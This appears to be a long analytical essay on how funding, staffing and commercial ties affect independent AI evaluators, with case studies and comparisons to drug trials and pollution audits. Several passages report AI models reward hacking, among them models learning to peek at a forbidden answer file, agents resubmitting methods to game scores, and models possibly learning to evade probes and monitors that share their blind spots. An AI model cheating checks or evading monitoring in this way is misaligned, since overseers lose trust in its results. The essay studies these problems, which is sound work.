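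The 50 held-out problems let Epoch look for signs of cheating. If a model had memorised the solutions that OpenAI possessed, it should do much better on those problems than on the others. The check is fairly coarse, however. For a model that can really solve a quarter of such problems, the 95% margin of error on 50 problems is about

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. A score of 60% on the problems OpenAI had seen and 25% on the held-out ones would be damning, but a gap of five points could easily be luck.

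When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and measured a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a more powerful set-up with more computing, or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one that OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch's result made its own funder's best-known claim about the benchmark look weaker. Its decision to publish is some evidence of its editorial independence, which it lists among its conditions for accepting work.

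Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It lists its commercial partners by year and says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The list includes OpenAI for the original FrontierMath benchmark and for two FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been partners. Coefficient gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences later supported a pilot for a new set of unsolved problems.

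Epoch's disclosure is much better than in 2024, but it gives sums for nearly all its large donations and none for its work with companies. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI paid for a minor project or a substantial part of a year's budget. The list also omits which problems each partner may see. This matters more than the price when judging a benchmark, because a company that knows the questions has an advantage even if it paid nothing for them.

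## Whether funding changes findings

Both defenders and critics of industry funding could cite the FrontierMath case, but one case can't settle whether funding changes findings in general. Funding can affect which topics researchers choose, how they design studies, how they report results, or how willing they are to offend a company whose help they need. These effects leave different kinds of evidence, and some leave very little.

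### Four routes of influence

A funder can affect which topics are studied without changing any results. If a company pays for studies of why people share false news, but not for studies of the software that decides which news they see, journals will fill with studies of readers, all of which may be accurate. In a 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a process called industrial selection, in which a company picks scientists whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. Those scientists publish more, win promotion and end up editing journals, although nobody has changed their mind. Detecting this would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers studied before and after the funding began. Without the earlier data, one could not tell whether the company had changed anyone's interests.

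A funder can influence findings more directly through study design. METR published a separate time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol for each way of counting its cheating. An evaluator who published only one could have made the model look ordinary or astonishing without stating anything false.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that researchers in two Meta studies were lenient about benefits and strict about effects that might embarrass the company. Their example concerns the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, but Meta's researchers accepted 0.1 in a study of how Facebook benefits people's well-being. When Meta and academics studied the 2020 US election, they measured a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump after people left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for testing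 many outcomes, which is good practice, raised it to 0.076, so they classed the effect as not significant. People with no stake in the results could look for evidence of biased design by repeating a study with other defensible choices.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose a company and an independent laboratory each run 20 tests of a model, and each gets 10 favourable results. The laboratory publishes all 20, while the company publishes its 10 favourable results and only four of the others. As a result, 71% of the company's published tests are favourable, compared with 50% of the laboratory's. Readers could catch this only if both had publicly registered their tests before they knew the results.

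Self-censorship is the hardest to document. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who rely on a company's API may hesitate to publish work based on data they gathered without its permission. This can happen without any threat from the company, so there may be no written record of pressure. Evidence has to come from the researchers themselves or from comparing their drafts with what they published.

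### Studies of industry-funded AI papers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies to the tobacco industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that companies such as Google tried to select and groom friendly academics. An early count found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Counting ties shows how many people a company could influence, but not whether they reached different conclusions from everyone else.

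The largest recent study, Gnewuch and Ruas's *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and identifies their funders from the acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| | Industry funding | Public or non-profit funding | No funding found |
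|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| Mean age of the papers they cite (years) | 4.79 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| Share of their citations that go to their ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

The citation gap is large, but Gnewuch and Ruas make it look larger by reporting that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of the rest. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, and the index grows more slowly than the number of papers. If industry had funded five times as many equally good papers, its 12% would have fallen. The median citation counts don't fall just because a group has more papers.

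Funding type explains about 1.8% of the variation in citations. They report 13.3%, but 0.133 is the correlation, and the share of variation explained is its square.

The other two claims in the paper's full title, greater insularity and a larger bias towards recent work, have weaker support. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2% more than average, but on the same measure the other two groups cited their own group at even higher rates. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, but the gap between 4.79 and 5.03 years is about three months.

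None of this shows that company money changed a result, because Gnewuch and Ruas did not record what any paper concluded. A paper can attract citations because a company funded a well-known researcher, or because it introduced a useful tool, as the paper on Meta's programming library PyTorch did. The similar spread of fields is slightly reassuring about topics, but "computer vision" includes both a paper on faster image recognition and one on racial bias in it. The acknowledgements also don't cover free tokens and early access to models, which matter more to evaluators today than grants do, and the data end in 2022.

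### Social media research

Better evidence on choice of topic comes from research on social media, which some of the same companies fund. In a 2026 count, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for any author who had worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the journals' disclosure periods of three to five years. They found a tie for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles contained any sign of one. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

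They then sorted the articles into five topics by their shared references. Ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation, which often tests reactions to false headlines, and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics. The other three topics (mental health, political behaviour and social networks) had about as many ties as expected. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring studies of users to studies of products, but it appeared in only two of the five topics.

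Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or supported people whose priorities already suited the companies. Prominent scientists may also simply attract company money. The study defines ties broadly, so a Microsoft grant counts as a tie for an article about Twitter. But public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked the CVs of journal editors, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor also appeared in the public data. The researchers declare ties of their own, including Microsoft's support for a research centre where two of them work.

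The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration. Nobody seems to have run the same count on AI evaluators, but their field is small, so a company that chose its partners for their outlook could affect a large part of it.

### Drug trials

Medicine has the strongest evidence that sponsors affect results. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies for its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review's risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies will.

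| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms is too uncertain to use. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checklist of good methods, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the bias.

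*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives under different sponsors, so its results can't be explained by drug companies testing better drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

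Across Oostrom's whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial (an extra 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35). It was also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement. Oostrom found little difference in dosage, length or patients between sponsored and unsponsored trials. When she added unpublished trials, most of the effect disappeared, so the main cause was that sponsors published their good results and left others unpublished. The effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005.

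The part about reporting applies fairly well to AI. AI companies run many tests in private, choose which to publish, and aren't required to register them beforehand. But the trials are more like the tests a company reports in its own system card than like METR's reviews, because the sponsor's staff were often among the authors. The 49% figure doesn't apply to AI, because Oostrom could compare hundreds of results only where psychiatrists measure depression on standard scales, and there is no similar scale for whether a model deceives its users.

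### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

AI companies that hire outside evaluators resemble factories that hire their own auditors, and economists have run an experiment on such factories. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than honest measurement usually cost. Some auditors probably did not take the readings at all.

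The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made a false pass 80% less likely. The improvement held when the researchers compared the work of the same audit firms under both sets of rules at the same time, so it did not come from picking more honest firms. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations,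 and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed. METR refuses fees for its risk assessments, but the company still decides whom to invite, and no second team repeats the measurements. The experiment doesn't show whether removing the fee alone would have helped, which also weakens proposals for pooled funding that rely on it.

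The incentive found in the Gujarat study of pollution auditors applies to any AI evaluator that a company selects, pays and can drop, but the effect is probably not the same size. Gujarat's auditors filed reports that the regulator hardly read, at prices too low to cover the work, while AI evaluators usually publish under their own names and depend on their reputations. However, an AI evaluation is harder to check than a pollution reading, which another engineer can verify ten days later. Few outsiders get the same access as the AI evaluator, so a biased evaluation might go undetected for longer. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

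Research on credit ratings deals more directly with large firms that sell several services. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Koivula and Tlaie make the same point with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Accenture has a comparable mix of interests in its work for Anthropic, but nobody has measured whether this affects its findings.

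### Unwelcome findings

AI evaluators have published many things that were probably unwelcome to companies, including Apollo's and the British institute's findings on GPT-5.5 and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. Apollo generally charges for its work, and all three rely on companies for access. These cases are evidence against the claim that companies dictate what evaluators publish.

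Unwelcome findings appear even in fields with a measured funding bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 trials with industry funding, and in 45 of them, or 11%, the results did not favour the sponsor. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Looking only at the 45 could make drug companies seem open about unwelcome results. To judge AI evaluators, one would need to know how many unwelcome findings they made and did not publish.

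It is also harder to tell which findings an AI company would find unwelcome. A drug company always wants its drug to work, but a finding that a model is an expert hacker alarms regulators and impresses customers. The same is true when METR finds that a model has a long time horizon, meaning it can complete tasks that take people a long time. An evaluator that wanted to please an AI company might not know whether to exaggerate or play down a model's abilities.

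The best evidence of influence in AI comes from METR's and Redwood's admissions that concern about keeping companies' cooperation affected some of their published work. METR takes no fees for such work, so dependence on access alone seems able to cause self-censorship. The only judgments of how much this mattered are the evaluators' own, and evaluators who admit to being influenced are probably more careful than those who don't.

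### Philanthropic funders

Industrial selection can also happen without industry funding. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe will naturally fund people who share the fear, and they will train students and review each other's papers. Bo and colleagues cite scholars who argue that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and related movements have made its outlook too uniform and excluded outsiders. A governance researcher told them that "the safety groups have money and presence" at a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Another interviewee, who helps review grants, saw encouraging signs that funders were starting to support research on people and society. These are individuals' impressions, and they suggest different things.

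Gnewuch and Ruas give some reason to think that funders of every kind create circles of researchers who cite one another. Papers with public or non-profit funding cited their own group more heavily than industry-funded papers cited theirs, perhaps because grant programmes and review panels bring the same people together. But the study combines governments with charities, so it can't isolate the effect of a foundation like Coefficient Giving.

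A foundation has no product to protect, but a study that found the danger exaggerated would weaken the case for its grants. It could therefore prefer findings that the risk is large, while a company could prefer findings that it is small. These preferences don't necessarily cancel out, because the two funders may still agree on which questions to fund.

The influence of foundations would be easier to test than that of companies, because foundations often publish their grants with dates and amounts. A researcher could check whether people changed topics after receiving a grant, compared with similar applicants who were rejected, though the foundation would have to release the names of those applicants. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable, and that unpredictability gives grantees another reason to follow a funder's changing interests.

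### What nobody has tested for AI

Researchers have shown that industry-funded AI papers attract more citations, and AI evaluators have admitted that their need for access affected what they wrote. The claims that company money makes AI evaluators lenient, or makes them withhold bad results, rest on analogy with audits and drug research. The analogy justifies suspicion of a paid evaluation, but it doesn't show how much a reader should discount one. Nobody has tested whether evaluators with company money rate the same model higher than evaluators without it.

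Oostrom's method would suit the question. Two groups with different funders would test the same version of a model in the same way. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 on FrontierMath look like such a pair, but the two tested different versions of the model. One pair would prove little in any case. If half of independent evaluations were favourable and company money raised that share as much as sponsorship does in Cochrane's review, to 63.5%, the number of evaluations needed in each group would be about

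(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.635 × 0.365) / (0.635 − 0.5)² ≈ 207.

This sample size allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study of 75 system cards found only about 166 outside evaluations. Having both groups test each model would reduce the number of evaluations needed, because differences between models would no longer affect the comparison.

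Researchers could test whether funding changes findings by paying some evaluators with the developer's money and others from a neutral fund. For a closed model, the company would have to give both groups the same access. For an open-weight model, researchers would not need to ask for access, but the experiment would test only the effect of the fee, not the effect of fearing to lose access, since nobody can take an open-weight model away.

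## Where independent and commercial work compete

An AI company can weaken an independent organisation without affecting its findings, by hiring its best people, buying it or training models on its tests. The harm depends partly on whether what the company takes is rival, the economists' term for something that leaves less for everyone else when one person uses it. A researcher's working week is rival because nobody can spend the same hours at a university and at OpenAI, whereas any number of laboratories can use a published method at once.

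### People

According to Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2011 and 42% went to universities. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to universities. "Industry" here includes banks and small start-ups as well as the big AI companies. The number of graduates also grew, so universities don't necessarily have fewer AI researchers than before.

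In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin tried to measure what universities lost when AI professors left for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money, most likely because they had learned less. A company that hires a professor therefore also takes some of the university's teaching. But they counted start-ups, so their result is little evidence of whether outside research on AI safety suffers in the same way.

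Nobody seems to have made a similar count for non-profit evaluators, but people are known to have moved in both directions. Beth Barnes and Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and now work at METR. Goodfire, the interpretability company working inside OpenAI, drew its team from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). These people bring with them things that papers seldom contain, such as a sense of which training problems company staff worry about and which they ignore.

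Evaluators probably lose more from each departure than companies do. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so one resignation removes more than 2% of them. A company with 5,000 employees would have to lose more than 100 people to lose the same share. The company can also outbid METR for a replacement, given that Anthropic pays a junior economist nearly three times what a typical professor earns. When researchers publish their methods, the spread of knowledge may make up for these losses, but it does so less well for evaluation, because someone still has to test the next model.

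Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, or waits between industry and auditing jobs, which would also cost the evaluator money. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on them. Suppose an evaluator pays $250,000 a year, a company pays $650,000, and a researcher plans to work for the evaluator for three years before moving to the company. If she has to wait an extra year on the lower salary, she loses $400,000, or about $133,000 for each year of evaluation. To offset this, the evaluator would have to pay her roughly $383,000 a year.

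A waiting period in the other direction, for people who leave a company and then want to investigate it, would waste knowledge. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, had been METR's main technical contact there and would know where to look in a new investigation. A year's delay would keep him away from OpenAI's systems until much of what he knows is out of date. It would also keep out someone with a grievance, which OpenAI could fairly call the purpose of the rule.

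### Firms that check and supply

In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million, less than a year after its founding, to develop Ember, a platform that lets customers read and adjust a model's internal computations. Anthropic was among the investors. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. It says that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the same report, adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either a purchase for more than $5 billion or another commercial arrangement.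 The companies did not agree on a sale. thezvi wrote that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which may be right, but a proposal from one executive is not necessarily a formal offer.

Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Its independence also benefits the public, because a Goodfire owned by OpenAI could hardly examine Anthropic's models. Goodfire now has staff inside OpenAI, while Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, owns some of Goodfire's shares. Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to IT之家, so the stake matters more because secrets could leak through it than because it gives Anthropic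 influence.

Scale AI shows what can happen to a supplier that doesn't stay neutral. Its main business was preparing training data for AI companies, and it also ran a laboratory that tested their models. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute under which developers could have Scale test a model and then choose whether to share the results with governments. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale soon after, presumably because they didn't want a company part-owned by a competitor to see what they were training their models on.

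When a firm both evaluates an AI company's models and sells it tools, the conflict of interest depends mostly on how much the firm earns from each. Suppose it earns $1 million from evaluations and $10 million from tools. If a harsh report carries a 20% risk of losing the tools contract, the report costs the firm an expected $2 million, twice its evaluation fee. Banning evaluation fees that depend on the result would not remove this pressure, because it comes from the tools contract.

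A supplier may also end up judging its own work. On 5 November 2026 Goodfire published a method for discouraging cheating during training, which Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The method uses probes, tiny models trained to recognise the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept. In one test, Goodfire's researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to peek almost every time. Goodfire's method also uses the probe's signal in the reward, so a model gets a smaller reward if it reaches the answer by cheating.

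The researchers have tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. If OpenAI adopted it, Goodfire would be monitoring training runs that its own product had shaped, and it would be awkward for Goodfire to report that the product had failed. A model trained against a probe might also learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect, making the probe less useful for monitoring. Someone with different probes and no stake in these ones would be better placed to check whether that had happened.

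The public accounts don't mention OpenAI using the method. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI and all four of its assessors calling the work a collaboration, but that seems accurate for Goodfire, whose role is to help OpenAI's staff. The problem is that OpenAI lists Goodfire with Apollo, METR and Transluce under "independent assessment".

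Apollo Research has moved more gradually towards selling products. On its first birthday, it described itself as an evaluation organisation (Apollo Research, 2024). By May 2026, it was hiring a product engineer for its monitoring business, and evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research, after the study of how scheming might arise in future models (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), which announces the organisation's four months inside OpenAI, appears on a website with a banner inviting visitors to try its product, Watcher.

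One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to judge whether people could detect a model's plans to subvert its developers. A firm that sells monitoring, as Apollo does, gains from a bad verdict because companies with AI agents will then want better monitors. It also gains from staying friendly with OpenAI, a possible customer and a source of access. These incentives conflict, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, and a reader can't tell which was stronger in a given report. On the other hand, people who build monitors learn how monitors fail. Apollo reported unflattering findings on GPT-5.5 after it had started its product business, so that business had evidently not made it timid.

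Commercial and non-profit work can also benefit each other without a contract governing what each side may say. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes its models along with the data and code used to train them. Ai2 reports that Goodfire used this material to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. This helped Goodfire develop its tools, and Ai2 learned what was wrong with its training data.

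### Tests that become training material

A benchmark with automatic scoring is a set of tasks plus a program that checks whether each answer is right. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things. An evaluator runs the model once and records the score, while a developer runs it thousands of times and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. If an outsider spends a year writing a good test and makes it public, any company can train on it for free.

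Companies can also benefit from a test without copying its questions. They can see which skill it measures, train on similar tasks, and report a higher score a few months later. Scale presented this as an advantage of its service, since developers could use the results "to improve performance before deployment". The public also benefits when the test measures resistance to jailbreaks, but when it measures skill at research mathematics, outsiders have helped a company make its model more capable, which some of them may not have intended. For example, many of FrontierMath's mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role.

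A question's power to measure is rival even though its text isn't. Once one company has trained on it, the score tells everybody less.

Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard, is meant to avoid this by having no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, the visitor picks the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking. Companies still found ways to tune models for it. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd.

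Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that the leaderboard's rules favoured a few large companies. LMArena let some of them test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta alone before Llama 4's release. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also found that a small model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on a test resembling the leaderboard, but won 49.9% when 70% of its training data came from the Arena.

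LMArena replied that the paper contained inaccuracies, that it had openly described pre-release testing more than a year earlier, and that a company that submits more models than its rivals isn't treating them unfairly. It also saw no point in showing scores for models that the public can't use.

The last argument is reasonable but doesn't deal with selection. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the leaderboard measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The best score of the 27 will on average be about 20 points too high, while the score of a company that submits one version will on average be correct. LMArena's defenders can answer that the versions aren't equally good, so the winner scores highest partly because it is a better model. Fresh votes on the released model would remove the effect of luck, but the company would still benefit from 27 rounds of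 feedback on what visitors like, which makes its model better at pleasing visitors and perhaps at nothing else.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere sells models that compete on the leaderboard. LMArena was changing from a university project into a venture-backed company.

Epoch AI had a related dispute in the same month. Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director who had apologised over FrontierMath, launched a start-up called Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize's stated aim was to automate all work. To help make models more capable, it planned to build benchmarks, training data and simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn jobs by trial and error.

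Critics in the AI safety community felt misled. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, said it looked like confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable models. The founders saw nothing to apologise for, arguing that full automation would make people enormously richer. Epoch's reports were public, so companies could have used them even if its staff had never left. But the three took with them skills and reputations they had built at a non-profit, funded largely by donors, many of whom worry about AI advancing too fast. It is hard to see how a funder could prevent this, because designing a good test takes nearly the same skills as designing a good training exercise.

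### Automated researchers

AI companies may also need fewer outside ideas if their own models can do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic in August. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce each one in a small open-weight model.

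Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of past research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

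(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%, which gives a score of 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores across benchmarks, which favours methods that work on all of them. For example, scores of 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.08 on another give √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, and a zero on either gives zero overall. Methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified.

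For comparison, the researchers recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on one of the faults.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours |
| Faults covered | Ten | Seven |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per fault | 30 ideas in total |
| Feedback on results | After every attempt | None |
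| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent | $150 |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. The agents' methods also reduced the faults on an unseen benchmark, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting agents with a human idea made no difference across 30 runs.

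Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise after seeing a result. They add that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy measurements and so is biased upwards, the same effect as on the Arena leaderboard. If every method were equally good, the best of 150 measurements would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four, roughly the number the humans had per fault, would be only about one standard deviation above. The researchers also acknowledge that staff at the leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

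The experiment shows that AI agents can find a decent fix for a fault that someone has already learned to measure. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost under $1,000, plus computing. A university group could afford that, and the code is public. For this kind of work, the agents may help poorly funded outsiders at least as much as rich companies.

The agents also depended on other people's research. For power seeking, 95% of the methods they proposed used preference optimisation, mostly a version that Stanford researchers published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but they tried this only once. Outsiders also wrote many of the benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their fixes did not carry over to other tests, so they needed several good benchmarks for each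 fault.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The improved version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit score, and it dealt with only the ten known faults. Outsiders can't rerun this test because they don't have the early version.

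Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a plan to have each generation of AI agents help align the next could fail even if the agents don't sabotage the research. Much of the research consists of vague tasks that have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. The agents could therefore produce a persuasive case for safety that contains an error neither they nor their human colleagues notice. The company would then release the next model in the false belief that it had solved alignment.

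Chen and colleagues chose tasks that avoid this problem, but some agents still tried to cheat. Their monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result. But the monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and the monitor may have missed other attempts to cheat.

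This gives outside checkers more to do. Suppose a company adopts n automated fixes a year, a share e of them contain a hidden error, outsiders catch a share d of the errors, and each error they catch would have cost L. The checking is worth

n × e × d × L.

If a company produces 10 fixes a year, 10% of them are wrong, outside checkers catch half the errors and each error costs $4 million, outside checking is worth $2 million a year. With 100 fixes, it is worth $20 million. Automated research and outside checking are therefore complements here, provided that the checkers keep up. If they can examine only 10 fixes a year, the share of errors they catch (d) falls from 50% to 5% at 100 fixes, and the value stays at $2 million however many more the company produces.

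Outsiders who mainly contribute new training methods for well-known faults have more reason to worry, since AI agents can now try 150 such methods in two days. It becomes more valuable to find faults that nobody has measured yet, write several different tests for them, and check the fixes with tools the company didn't supply. This work needs experienced people, the ones AI companies most want to hire.

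## Schemes meant to protect independence

Evaluators must pay to keep experienced staff, and whoever funds them may gain influence over their work. Schemes to protect independence try to stop the funder from also choosing the evaluator, defining its task and dismissing it. Several US states have passed laws on outside assessment of AI since the spring of 2026, but most of these laws regulate evaluators and do not require companies to use them.

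### Five ways to pay

The table compares five arrangements. "Dismiss" includes quieter steps, such as not renewing a contract or a grant.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can dismiss it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays an evaluator it chose | The company | The company | The company looks for a lenient evaluator |
| Company pays an evaluator assigned to it | A regulator or other third party | The third party | The third party chooses badly or comes to favour the industry |
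| A levy feeds a pooled fund | The fund's administrator | The administrator | Companies gain influence over the administrator, or stop contributing if the levy is voluntary |
| Government pays | The government | The government, or a legislature that cuts the budget | Politics decides which risks matter |
| Donors pay | The donors, and the company that lets the evaluator in | Donors end their grants, or the company ends access | Donors support people who share their outlook, and the company can still refuse entry |

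Credit rating agencies showed how the first arrangement can fail. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. An agency could lose business by rating strictly, even if nobody asked it to be lenient.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can make a firm pay for a review by an independent expert. Either the authority or the firm may appoint the expert, so the scheme can belong in either of the first two rows.

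A pooled fund puts an administrator between the company and the evaluator. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's decisions on their posts, has a similar arrangement. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, and nobody can end a board member's contract without the consent of a separate group of trustees. This means Meta can't easily punish a member for an unwelcome ruling. But the trust needs more money from time to time, and the board depends entirely on Meta to provide it.

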